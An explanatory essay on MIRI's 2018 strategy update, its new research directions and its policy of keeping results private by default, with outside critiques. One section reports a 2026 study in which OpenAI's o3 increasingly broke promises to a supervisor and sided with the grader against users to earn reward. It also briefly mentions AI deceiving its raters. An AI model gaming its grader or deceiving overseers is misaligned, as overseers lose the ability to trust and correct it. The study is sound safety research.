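# MIRI's 2018 strategy update: its new research directions and its policy of keeping results private by default

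## How MIRI saw the path to advanced AI in 2017 and 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the strategy post *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* on 22 November 2018. MIRI's stated mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. In the post, it described an engineering-heavy research programme that it had begun in 2017, announced that it would keep most of its results private, and invited software engineers to apply for jobs. The post carries the byline of Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. Soares explained in a footnote that several staff members had put the text together, that he had supplied many of the ideas and a fair share of the words, and that his byline meant he endorsed the whole.

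The post concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. MIRI regarded AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe, especially if developers reached it using brute computing force and techniques that are hard to interpret. The standard method of modern machine learning is gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a system step by step to reduce its error. A system trained this way can work well even though its developers cannot say how it works.

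MIRI's older research agenda, Agent Foundations, dates from 2014. It is a mathematical study of how an agent that is part of its own environment should reason and decide. Soares and his colleague Benya Fallenstein wrote in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* that the largest number of tractable questions concerned how to design a system that would reliably pursue some set of objectives at all, even in situations its programmers never envisioned. Work on Agent Foundations continued alongside the new programme.

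### Shorter timelines, but no dates

The new programme followed a change of mind about timelines, that is, about how long it will be until someone builds AGI. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), published that April, the organisation reported that its senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely than before. It cited four pieces of evidence and added that the list was far from complete:

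- AI research was attracting more excitement and money, which would probably draw in more talented people.
- Scholars were paying more attention to AGI, and leading groups such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory had made it their stated goal.
- Research groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability.
- DeepMind's AlphaGo had gone within a few months from losing to the weakest human professionals at Go to dominating the strongest, without any large conceptual advance.

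Only AlphaGo is evidence about the technology itself. The other items concern money, attention and talent, which may speed up research but don't show how much research remains. MIRI concluded from AlphaGo that existing techniques met surprisingly few obstacles when scaled up to a task so hard for humans, and it lowered its estimate of how many conceptual breakthroughs AI still needed to match human ability in other fields.

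MIRI's researchers disagreed about how soon AGI would be developed. On average, they gave "moderately higher" probability to AGI before, for example, 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, though MIRI published no percentages. Their combined estimate still put medium-to-high probability on the research community not having developed AGI by then.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought nobody could predict precisely when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a major invention usually looks decades away until shortly before it arrives, even to its inventors. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years off. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three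 years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that people further from the research have even less warning, because progress depends on what the best-informed people know. He thought AlphaGo's techniques were more general than those behind earlier chess computers, but he did not claim to know whether its win at Go meant AGI within ten years.

The essay also drew on a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented at two machine learning conferences. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached 50% probability after 121 years. Others estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply, and their forecast reached 50% after 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap to mean that the respondents were giving numbers they had no way to estimate.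 One reader replied that the 121-year group had first answered questions about particular occupations, and may have given a later date for all occupations to stay consistent with those answers. This explanation undercuts Yudkowsky's suggestion that respondents gave socially expected answers, though the reader agreed that they had not thought their answers through.

MIRI concluded from the shorter timelines that fewer important new developers would enter the field before AGI, so relations with the existing ones mattered more. It also concluded that AGI was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time, which changed the research worth doing. MIRI had already written a second agenda with such a case in mind in 2016, on alignment for advanced machine learning systems. In a discussion under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, a contributor said the agenda rested on a pessimistic premise,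 that there would be little time before AGI and that the systems would not be much more principled than the deep learning of the day.

In the 2018 post, Soares wrote that MIRI was "quite uncertain" about humanity's deadline, and he gave no forecast comparable to the one for 2035. He said the speed of recent machine learning progress had somewhat alarmed many of MIRI's staff. Many of them thought short timelines were at least plausible, but there was significant disagreement, and he did not want a strategy that was safe only if timelines were short.

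### The route to a good outcome

How MIRI expected things to go well, if they did, is set out in the post for its 2017 fundraiser, dated 1 December. MIRI (2017) started from the outcome it wanted, asked for the likeliest way that outcome could come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do at the time. The result has eight steps, running backwards:

1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future is, for all sentient beings, and brings it about. MIRI thought that very little could yet be said with confidence about that future, and that anyone who rushed to lock in one conception of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
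2. Avoiding that haste takes a stable period, in which the people making decisions can gain the knowledge and judgement they lack. They might also use it to solve the alignment of fully autonomous AGI.
3. Before a stable period can begin, the acute risk has to end. As long as AGI might cause a catastrophe within a few decades, people must act under time pressure, and MIRI expected irreversible decisions made under such pressure to turn out very badly.
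4. To end the acute risk, someone has to use a risk-mitigating technology. MIRI wrote that a number of plausible future technologies would do, and named none.
5. The likeliest way to get such a technology in time is with the help of task-directed AGI, meaning systems that carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. Their builder might be anything from a small startup to a multinational collaboration.
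6. This requires a minimal aligned AGI, which is an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed to end the period of acute risk. MIRI expected each further capability to make alignment harder.
7. The project that builds it must have a technological lead long enough to spend substantial time on safety, and its developers must understand how the system works inside.
8. Such understanding depends on early steering. Leading researchers have to direct their efforts toward kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align, because MIRI did not expect developers to be able to align most other kinds afterwards without delays of several years.

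MIRI's own research aimed at the eighth step. MIRI studied gaps in the field's understanding of reasoning and decision-making, hoping to learn which approaches to AGI could be aligned and then share this with the leading developers.

Some readers took the list for MIRI's organisational plan. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explaining that MIRI was not trying to build AGI and that the list described what it would be least surprised to see happen "conditional on good outcomes". The list therefore describes the route MIRI thought success would most likely take, but doesn't estimate how likely success was.

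Bensinger also corrected some readers who had taken "minimal" to mean "minimally aligned". MIRI wanted developers to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and keep its capabilities to a minimum. A good design should also fail safely if the system turned out much more capable than its developers intended.

In the seventh step, MIRI asked developers to understand their system well enough to account for all of its AGI-grade computation, including which problems each part is working on and why the parts together are safe and effective. Developers should state and check every basic assumption behind that account, and change the system only in ways that keep the account possible. MIRI compared this to secure software, which engineers build so that a security professional can explain simply why it has no unforeseen vulnerabilities.

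MIRI called a project fit to do all this "operationally adequate" ("strategically adequate" in the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post). Such a project has strong operational security and can keep its research from spreading. It has enough resources, gives alignment heavy priority, and has a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a design could fail. It also has "trustworthy command" and "a commitment to the common good". Bensinger explained that trustworthy command meant, among other things, that everyone in charge understands how dangerous and difficult alignment is, and that non-technical leaders will not object if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abort the project. Commitment to the common good meant caring about both the welfare of people alive today and the long-term future, and having enough moral humility not to rush ahead with every idea that sounds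 good.

In December 2017, MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions, though it saw ways projects could come to meet them. It promised to say more about the criteria. Yudkowsky had written a fuller account that year, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), but MIRI did not release it until 30 May 2022. Bensinger said in the comments that the staff had repeatedly failed to produce a revised draft they were happy with.

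### Research instead of outreach

In the 2018 post, Soares counted four dedicated teams working on technical problems in alignment: MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He also mentioned good researchers elsewhere, including at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which had a programme on the governance of AI.

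Soares nevertheless thought that outreach, influence and field-building made up "a large majority" of the research activity prompted worldwide by concern about AGI safety. He gave no count, and his category was broad enough to include people who chose technical problems with the stated goal of strengthening the field or drawing others into it. He named Paul Christiano of OpenAI as someone outside MIRI who was working directly on the core problems, and said that MIRI wanted more such work.

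MIRI therefore decided to aim only at research progress. Soares accepted that well-targeted outreach could be very valuable, but thought others were already doing it and that MIRI's comparative advantage lay in research. The decision went further than MIRI's plan of April 2017, when it had cut back broad outreach but still intended to exchange background views with OpenAI, DeepMind and the major funders. Bensinger (2018) linked to the update in *On MIRI's new research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Ben Pace commented there that keeping results private was a very bad strategy for building a field, but a sensible one for an organisation wholly focused on research.

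The decision only partly fits the 2017 scenario. Research could help with early steering and with understanding the system, but MIRI had to rely on other people to create an operationally adequate project and give it a lead over its competitors.

### How well the scenario holds together

MIRI justified the top of the scenario by arguing that if nobody knows what the best future is, it makes sense to gain time before deciding and to deal with the most urgent dangers first. These steps don't depend on any particular view of how AI works.

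The claim that ending the acute risk requires a new technology has much less support. MIRI stated it as an expectation and did not discuss in the fundraiser post whether governments could delay AGI for long enough through agreements or regulation. If they could, a stable period might begin without anyone first building an aligned AGI, and political work would be worth more than the scenario implies. MIRI itself turned to policy some years later.

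MIRI also asserted that AGI would come before any other technology able to end the acute risk. A reader of Bensinger's clarifications asked what the other technologies were, and guessed that they included whole brain emulation and human intelligence enhancement. MIRI's claim depends on when each technology will arrive, and Yudkowsky had argued two months earlier that people can rarely predict the timing of such developments with confidence more than a year or two ahead. The ordering may still be right, since AI was visibly attracting talent and money, but supporting it required a comparison with the rival technologies, which the fundraiser post doesn't make.

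MIRI argued for keeping the first AGI minimal because each added capability is one more thing to align and one more place for failure. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, questioned in the 2022 comments whether a limited task is the easier target. The phrase "without undesirable side effects" adds a great deal of hidden complexity to an instruction such as putting a strawberry on a plate. Kosoy suggested that what a given agent wants may have a fairly short mathematical description, so it might be easier to build an AI that works out what humans want and acts on it. Yudkowsky answered that developers would have to extract human preferences about situations far outside their data, with no sure way to check the results, because a very capable system could deceive the people rating it. He judged this much harder than training a system to accept correction. Neither had a working method. Even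 if Kosoy is right about difficulty, MIRI's argument about time pressure remains a reason to leave the larger question for later.

MIRI's research depended most on the last of these claims, that developers must choose an understandable kind of AGI early. The comparison with secure software makes this claim plausible but does not prove it. In 2018 MIRI restated it as its "sense" that an AGI built on principles similar to those of existing systems would be too opaque to align in practice, even after major progress in making such systems robust. Outsiders disputed how useful the resulting research would be. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) described this line of work as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

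Short timelines add a difficulty, because the sooner AGI arrives, the more it will probably resemble existing machine learning, and the less time there is to steer the field toward anything else. Soares acknowledged that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems, but a central theme of the new programme was an alternative to gradient descent.

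This last link could fail in two ways. Developers might find that they can align opaque systems through training and testing after all. MIRI's research would then matter less, and the world would be safer than MIRI feared. Or MIRI might be right about opaque systems, but the steering might fail. Then even a careful project with a lead would have nothing safe to build, and its lead would run out. Yudkowsky's later view was close to the second possibility. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he attributed his pessimism mainly to technical difficulties and said that a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop someone else from building a lethal AGI between three months and two years later.

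In a footnote to the fundraiser post, MIRI wrote that paths to good outcomes other than its own scenario were less probable but still likely enough to deserve some of the world's resources. It did not describe those paths.

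## The research programme and its aim of clearing up basic concepts

MIRI called the aim of its new programme deconfusion, which it defined in the 2018 post roughly as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Successful deconfusion produces a clear concept that other people can learn and use, and that may later lead to technology.

### What deconfusion means

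Soares's first example was infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. Written out, the puzzle leads to an absurd result:

8 + ∞ = ∞
8 + ∞ − ∞ = ∞ − ∞
8 = 0

Each step follows a rule that works for ordinary numbers. In the late nineteenth century, the mathematician Georg Cantor worked out which of these rules still hold for infinite collections. He defined two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off one to one. The first line is then true, because adding eight items to the front of the endless list 1, 2, 3 and so on, then renumbering everything, gives a list of the same size. The second line fails, and 8 = 0 doesn't follow, because "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. Removing all the whole numbers from the original list leaves nothing, removing only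 those above eight leaves eight, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many.

Soares wrote that even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity in the same way he was at ten. By twenty he was no longer confused, although he was a weaker mathematician than they were, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had developed since 1700.

Soares drew a similar lesson from physics. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed the intuition in what Soares describes as three lines of equations. In fact, Maxwell's 1865 paper had twenty equations, which Oliver Heaviside and others condensed only in the 1880s. Soares's point still holds, since physicists could build on Faraday's ideas much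 more easily once they had them in an exact form.

MIRI's own example was logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Standard probability theory requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what one already accepts. The statement that a distant digit of pi is a 7 must have a probability of either 1 or 0, even for someone with no time to calculate it, although a sensible estimate would be about 10%. Logical induction treats such probabilities as prices in a betting market. The prices are reasonable if no efficiently computable betting strategy could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. MIRI's researchers found an algorithm that produces such prices, but it is far too slow for practical use.

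Soares was excited that MIRI could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which it could not have done a few years earlier. The algorithm itself did not excite him, and he did not expect machine learning researchers to use the result. MIRI (2019) quoted him on the smaller steps that gave him a sense of progress, such as noticing that order theory, the mathematics of ordering and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated.

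Deconfusion differs from building a better AI system, which engineers can demonstrate by having it do something new. It also differs from robustness research, which tries to make current systems reliable on unusual or hostile inputs. MIRI said that its more principled algorithms would not be distinguishing cat pictures from other pictures any time soon. It guessed that most outsiders would find the work interesting academically but not practically.

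### Why MIRI thought clearer concepts were necessary

The 2018 post contains an argument for this research with five premises:

1. Smarter-than-human AI will apply very powerful optimisation to real problems, and the more powerful it is, the more precisely developers must aim it.
2. Present concepts of "optimisation" and "aiming" are too confused to allow that precision.
3. Developers can build AGI without better concepts.
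4. A small group can find better concepts, which then spread quickly once they are clear.
5. MIRI was well placed to find them in 2018 and for some years afterwards.

To support the second premise, Soares tried to explain why nobody worries that the Go program AlphaGo might take over the world. AlphaGo considers only a Go board, however much computing power it has, while a dangerous system would have to reason about the real world. He could not say exactly what reasoning about the real world meant. Ancient hunter-gatherers did it well without knowing any physics, and he had no good account of why their beliefs about forest spirits should count as a model of reality when a chessboard does not. He concluded that researchers could not yet state the alignment problem precisely.

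John Maxwell, commenting under Bensinger's link to the post, thought MIRI was causing some of the confusion itself. He pointed out that machine learning researchers nearly always use "optimization" to mean finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it to mean an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and often needed different algorithms. Separating the two meanings would remove one ambiguity but would not answer Soares's question about what it takes to reason about the real world.

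The fourth premise rests on a few successful examples, such as Faraday and Maxwell. Soares did not count the small groups that worked for years on ideas that led nowhere, so his examples show that such groups can succeed but not how often they do. He also argued that concern about AI risk spread among machine learning scientists only after its main proponents had cleared up their own ideas. In 1998, he wrote, even serious thinkers made confused remarks such as "we could just unplug it", whereas by 2018 a teenager could read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and skip that stage. Clearer arguments probably helped, but AI also became much more capable over those twenty years, which gave scientists another reason to take the risk seriously.

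For the fifth premise, Soares cited MIRI's record, which included logical induction, several decision theories and early statements of problems such as corrigibility (building a system that accepts correction). Most of this work was conceptual or mathematical, so it is good evidence that MIRI could do that kind of research but weaker evidence that it could succeed in a programme built around software.

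### Training for one target and getting another

Soares cited human evolution as evidence that AGI doesn't require better concepts. Evolution has no understanding, yet it produced general intelligence by selecting for the spread of genes. The resulting human brains pursue goals that only correlate with spreading genes. For example, people now enjoy ice cream and use birth control. He feared that developers might get AGI the same way, through large amounts of gradient descent, and find that it pursued something other than what they had trained it for. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019, and four co-authors described this problem that year in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which MIRI listed among its major publications.

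Evolution is only an analogy, but researchers have since studied the question in systems trained by the methods MIRI wanted to replace. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) examined OpenAI's language model o3 at several stages of its reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and the model is rewarded for those that score well. A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the developers and the grader agree, so the researchers made them disagree.

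They took two copies of the same model and trained them further on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish their coding assignment only by breaking the promise. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the researchers compared how often each copy did so:

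| Stage of training | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference also grew in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to regulators. In 14 evaluations on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions on average sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties, the model's choices changed much less over training. This makes it unlikely that later versions simply responded more strongly to the documents.

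Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations. The main finding comes from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

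Even so, this is much more direct evidence for Soares's worry than evolution is. It does not establish that o3 had a fixed internal goal, because the method cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval as an end from one that values it as a means to something else. The study supports MIRI's diagnosis more than its proposed remedy, because the researchers detected the problem by experimenting on an ordinary trained system, without a new theory of optimisation.

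### Three research themes

The new programme grew out of separate ideas by Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor around 2015. MIRI announced three themes.

The most ambitious of the new research directions was a search for new low-level foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent. Developers can apply gradient descent to almost any task for which they can measure error. MIRI wanted something just as broadly applicable, but transparent and easier to align from the start. It did not try to match machine learning in speed or efficiency. MIRI acknowledged that many ways of attempting this were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but thought its own approach had a chance.

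Charlie Steiner, another reader of Bensinger's post, wondered what an alternative could look like. A model that recognises cats has to be very complicated, and Steiner doubted that a different type of model could be much simpler. He suggested that, at best, researchers might arrange the complexity into reusable parts, each small enough for a person to understand and connected to only a few others. MIRI never explained whether its approach resembled this, so outsiders could not tell how it meant to deal with the complexity.

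Under the second theme, MIRI looked for parts of cognition that people could understand clearly as cognition. It did not want to return to "good old-fashioned AI", in which programmers write symbols and rules by hand, or to ignore the kind of processing found in neural networks, which does not divide into readable symbols.

The third theme was to experiment with alignment problems "deeper" than those researchers had previously tried out in software. MIRI did not name the problems. Elsewhere in the post, Soares wrote that the work might, for example, help show whether there is a reliable way to put an upper limit on the amount of optimisation inside an optimiser.

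MIRI kept the technical details private under the policy it announced in the same post. Outsiders therefore know the themes, the tools and some of the people, but not the algorithms, the experiments or their results.

### Haskell, type theory and the need for engineers

MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a functional programming language, in which programmers build software by combining functions much like those in mathematics. Every Haskell expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "function from text to a whole number", and the compiler checks that the types fit together before the program runs. Type theory is the mathematics behind such checks. In languages with dependent types, a type can state a detailed property, for example that a function always returns a sorted list. A program that passes the check is also a proof of that property.

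This suited research that tried to turn vague ideas into exact ones. MIRI told recruits they would be able to see clearly how their work was going, for example by whether their code passed the type checker or whether they had found a proof. But a type checker can only confirm that a program fits its specification, not that the specification captures anything important about alignment. On that question, MIRI admitted that people would for now have to judge its progress "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations.

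The software gave engineers a way to contribute. In December 2017, MIRI planned to hire about ten researchers over two years, mostly software engineers who could implement experiments, and warned donors that most experiments fail. Previously, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician who shared its research taste very closely. By 2018, it thought the new work gave researchers enough guidance that it could relax that requirement. Applicants needed to be as capable as a very good Google programmer, but they didn't need a doctorate or a background in machine learning.

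The best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, who maintains many of the most widely used Haskell libraries. MIRI (2018) announced his arrival six days after the strategy post. Kmett was to split his time between helping the research team grow and developing his own programming language, meant to make it easier to write very complex programs with known desirable properties. MIRI said this language was independent of the new research directions and not part of its core research, so Kmett's public work reveals little about the private programme. A year later, MIRI reported that he had also contributed ideas to its engineering projects.

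### How the new work differed from Agent Foundations

Agent Foundations also aimed at deconfusion, but mostly through mathematics. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) divided the work into four main areas:

- **Embedded world-models:** how an agent can model an environment that is larger than itself and contains it.
- **Decision theory:** how an agent should compare the consequences of actions it might take.
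- **Robust delegation:** how to build a very capable agent that people can trust with a task.
- **Subsystem alignment:** how to stop parts of a system from pursuing unintended goals.

MIRI rated its yearly progress in each area from 1 to 5 but left out research it did not expect to publish soon, so the ratings cannot show how the new programme was doing.

MIRI said the new work approached the same sort of problem from new angles, and that readers who were not excited by logical induction probably wouldn't like the new work either. The new research sometimes overlapped with the Agent Foundations research. While working mainly on the former, Soares solved the original version of the tiling agents problem from Agent Foundations, which concerns how an agent can trust successors that reason as powerfully as it does. He promised a paper soon, or at least eventually.

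MIRI did less work on its 2016 agenda for aligning advanced machine learning systems. In its review of 2017, MIRI (2018) called those problems highly important but less obviously tractable, and reported that the researchers working on them had moved to other projects. MIRI was cutting back its work on machine learning just as it came to think that AGI would probably resemble machine learning. This makes sense if such systems are too opaque to align, but otherwise MIRI gave up the more useful of its agendas.

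### Outside assessments of MIRI's approach

Nobody outside MIRI could review the new programme in detail, but Daniel Dewey had assessed the older one in 2017. Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded MIRI. He looked at "highly reliable agent design", the part of Agent Foundations that seeks a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions.

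Dewey gave about a 20% chance that this research, once mature, would significantly help developers build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other research. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped anyone fix a problem in a real one, and he thought the first advanced systems might not fit MIRI's descriptions at all. The work had little support from AI researchers, including those Open Philanthropy had asked to review MIRI's papers.

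Dewey saw more promise in training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He relied on Paul Christiano, who disputed the need for great precision, arguing that a system needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they don't want it to kill them. Christiano thought a system with a roughly correct idea of human wishes would ask what to do and avoid manipulating anyone, and its understanding could improve from there. The findings of Højmark and colleagues count somewhat against this hope, since a model may learn what earns approval and follow that instead of what people want. But Dewey also expected early systems to reveal some of their failures before AI became extremely powerful, and these findings are an example.

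Soares replied that some mistakes look small early in a design but become very hard to correct. He compared them to the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, an early 1970s decision that still causes security holes. He worried that developers would struggle, late in a project, to work out how to direct a system's reasoning at the right problem. He did not think AGI code had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He named the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as examples of useful basic theory.

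Dewey still favoured funding MIRI at about its existing size, because few others would do this research and he respected the judgement of the people who believed in it. He also thought that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance that most philosophers had overlooked. If he was right, a lack of outside interest is weak evidence against MIRI's ideas, and good concepts spread less readily than Soares expected.

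Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research, and in October 2017 awarded it $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for the increase. An outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably, and Open Philanthropy had by then made several other AI safety grants, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its technical advisers' views, but it now had a stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable.

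MIRI welcomed the grant in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) as a sign that the funder viewed its technical output more favourably, and it reprinted the sceptical passage in full. The favourable review concerned a published result from Agent Foundations, and MIRI had released nothing comparable from the new programme for a reviewer to examine.

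## Why MIRI kept its results private by default

MIRI withheld its new research under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". It wrote in the 2018 post that most results found within the organisation "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually base such a decision on a specific safety benefit it expected from the release. Academic researchers, by contrast, normally publish unless they have a reason not to.

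### From a temporary measure to a general rule

MIRI had kept individual results private before. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviews AI safety charities for donors each year, knew of a result from 2010 that was still private in 2018. MIRI also held back logical induction while it checked whether the idea was dangerous, which took almost six months by one account.

In April 2017, MIRI announced that its new exploratory work would stay private at least until late that year, and it planned to reconsider in the autumn. It did not know whether the work would also help capabilities research, and it did not want to bring AGI closer and leave less time for alignment. It also wanted to spare researchers from having to consider whether each new result was safe to publish. In a footnote, it supported a wider norm that research groups unsure whether a result would hasten AGI should lean towards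 keeping it private, unless they have strong reasons to share it.

By November 2018 the policy had no end date and covered most results. Larks had expected the secret research to add to MIRI's public work, not to replace most of it. Soares explained that MIRI had avoided such a policy in earlier years because of its drawbacks, but could accept them now that it put less weight on outreach and had more money.

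The news site Axios reported the change on 28 November 2018 in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, calling the policy "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to worries about openness in AI research. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful at least because others could learn from its consequences.

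### Who could still publish

The policy allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger announced his move to MIRI in the 2019 post *What I'll be doing at MIRI* and wrote that his research would remain public by default. He and MIRI had agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception. Hubinger thought it important to work with the wider machine learning community. He would review his results for possible harm and try to publish anything that did not seem to pose a meaningful risk.

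Soares commented under the announcement that a research programme should be public, without much bureaucracy, if everyone involved thinks it obviously should be. That December, MIRI referred donors to his remarks as an example of how it left decisions to its researchers. Soares expected default privacy to help mainly those who felt some unease about publishing. But he warned that because machine learning researchers are rewarded for publishing, many people would call their work obviously safe when the evidence did not justify it.

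The 2018 definition requires someone to expect a specific benefit from publishing a result. Soares's comment is looser, requiring only that nobody on the project has doubts. Researchers on the new programme did have doubts, so their work would stay private under either version.

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate funded by MIRI, reported in 2019 that the policy had no direct effect on her. She published the vast majority of her work and held back mainly early ideas that she did not develop. If a line of research seemed likely to increase risk, she did not pursue it. MIRI wanted its own researchers to be free to pursue such ideas in private and judge them later.

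Conjecture, an alignment company founded in 2022, restricted information differently, by labelling its projects secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, while a private one was open to a defined group, such as the company's staff. Unlike these labels, MIRI's definition only separates the organisation from everyone else.

An organisation can restrict only the findings it knows to be dangerous, such as an exploitable weakness in an encryption system. MIRI's policy also covered results whose consequences nobody could yet foresee, which makes it harder to justify.

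### Whether alignment research could speed up AGI

In giving his reasons, Soares was describing his own thinking, not making an argument that should convince any rational person in his position. He thought that if MIRI worked out how to build systems that can be aligned, the same ideas might help others build more capable ones. He illustrated this with two examples from mathematics.

One of Soares's examples was interval arithmetic. Computers store many numbers only approximately. A computer that keeps three decimal places stores one third as 0.333, and multiplying this by three gives 0.999 instead of 1. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper limit, here 0.333 and 0.334. Multiplying both by three gives 0.999 and 1.002, and the true answer must lie between them. The method takes more work than ordinary arithmetic, so it cannot speed up a calculation. Its only benefit is that the user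 knows how large the error could be. Soares wrote that if MIRI's results were like this, it should share them as widely as possible.

The other example was probability theory. It isn't enough on its own to build a program that recognises a cat in a picture, and an engineer can build one without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. If MIRI's results played a similar role, publishing them might do more harm than good.

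Soares found both outcomes plausible and did not think anyone could tell in advance which ideas would lead to which outcome. He concluded that MIRI should delay releases, perhaps for a very long time.

Soares's argument is weakest on timing. Theoretical ideas can take a long time to affect AI capabilities. Probability theory, for example, existed for centuries before anyone used it to classify pictures. Soares accepted that if AGI was close, MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence capabilities research. Secrecy would then prevent little harm, while other alignment researchers would lose help they needed soon. If AGI was far off, both capabilities and alignment researchers would have longer to use MIRI's ideas. The case for secrecy therefore depends on which group would gain more. Soares did not want to rely on timelines being short, but he did not estimate which group would gain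 more.

MIRI worried about publishing logical induction but did so in 2016. Two years later, Soares wrote that machine learning researchers were not using it. This suggests that MIRI was too cautious in this case, though two years is a short time for basic theory to find use.

### Thinking freely in private

The policy was also meant to help researchers think. According to MIRI, many held back from new ideas when they did not yet know whether those ideas could advance capabilities. Soares had noticed this in himself, and he feared that the ideas they avoided might include most of the deep ones they were looking for.

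MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed research rooms, where everyone knew that no idea would leave the room, except perhaps after a long and irritating process that had everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely. Soares added that the privacy helped even when a worry about an idea turned out to be silly, because researchers could share the idea with colleagues and assess the danger before publishing.

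These self-reports are the only evidence MIRI gave. It did not say how many people took part or compare the ideas they produced in private with those they produced in the open. A retreat also gives people uninterrupted time together, which may explain part of the effect. Even if the reports are accurate, they support privacy only while researchers are still thinking. MIRI could have offered much of the same freedom by promising to review ideas later and publish the harmless ones.

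David Manheim, commenting under Bensinger's link to the post, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent some threats because this could give bad actors ideas. He said that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses has a real downside. MIRI's policy let researchers discuss their thinking freely with colleagues but made them keep more of it from everyone else. One commenter under Hubinger's announcement warned that people who accept a secret may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all, for fear of letting it slip.

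Soares also thought privacy would help researchers concentrate, though he saw this as a smaller benefit. He noted that isolated people have often done early scientific work, and that startup founders find it useful to work in secret. Ben Pace found this persuasive and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said three years of solitary work gave him confidence in his own judgement. Larks pointed out that many talented, reclusive teams have also spent years on pointless work.

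### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described an earlier period of secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. Researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

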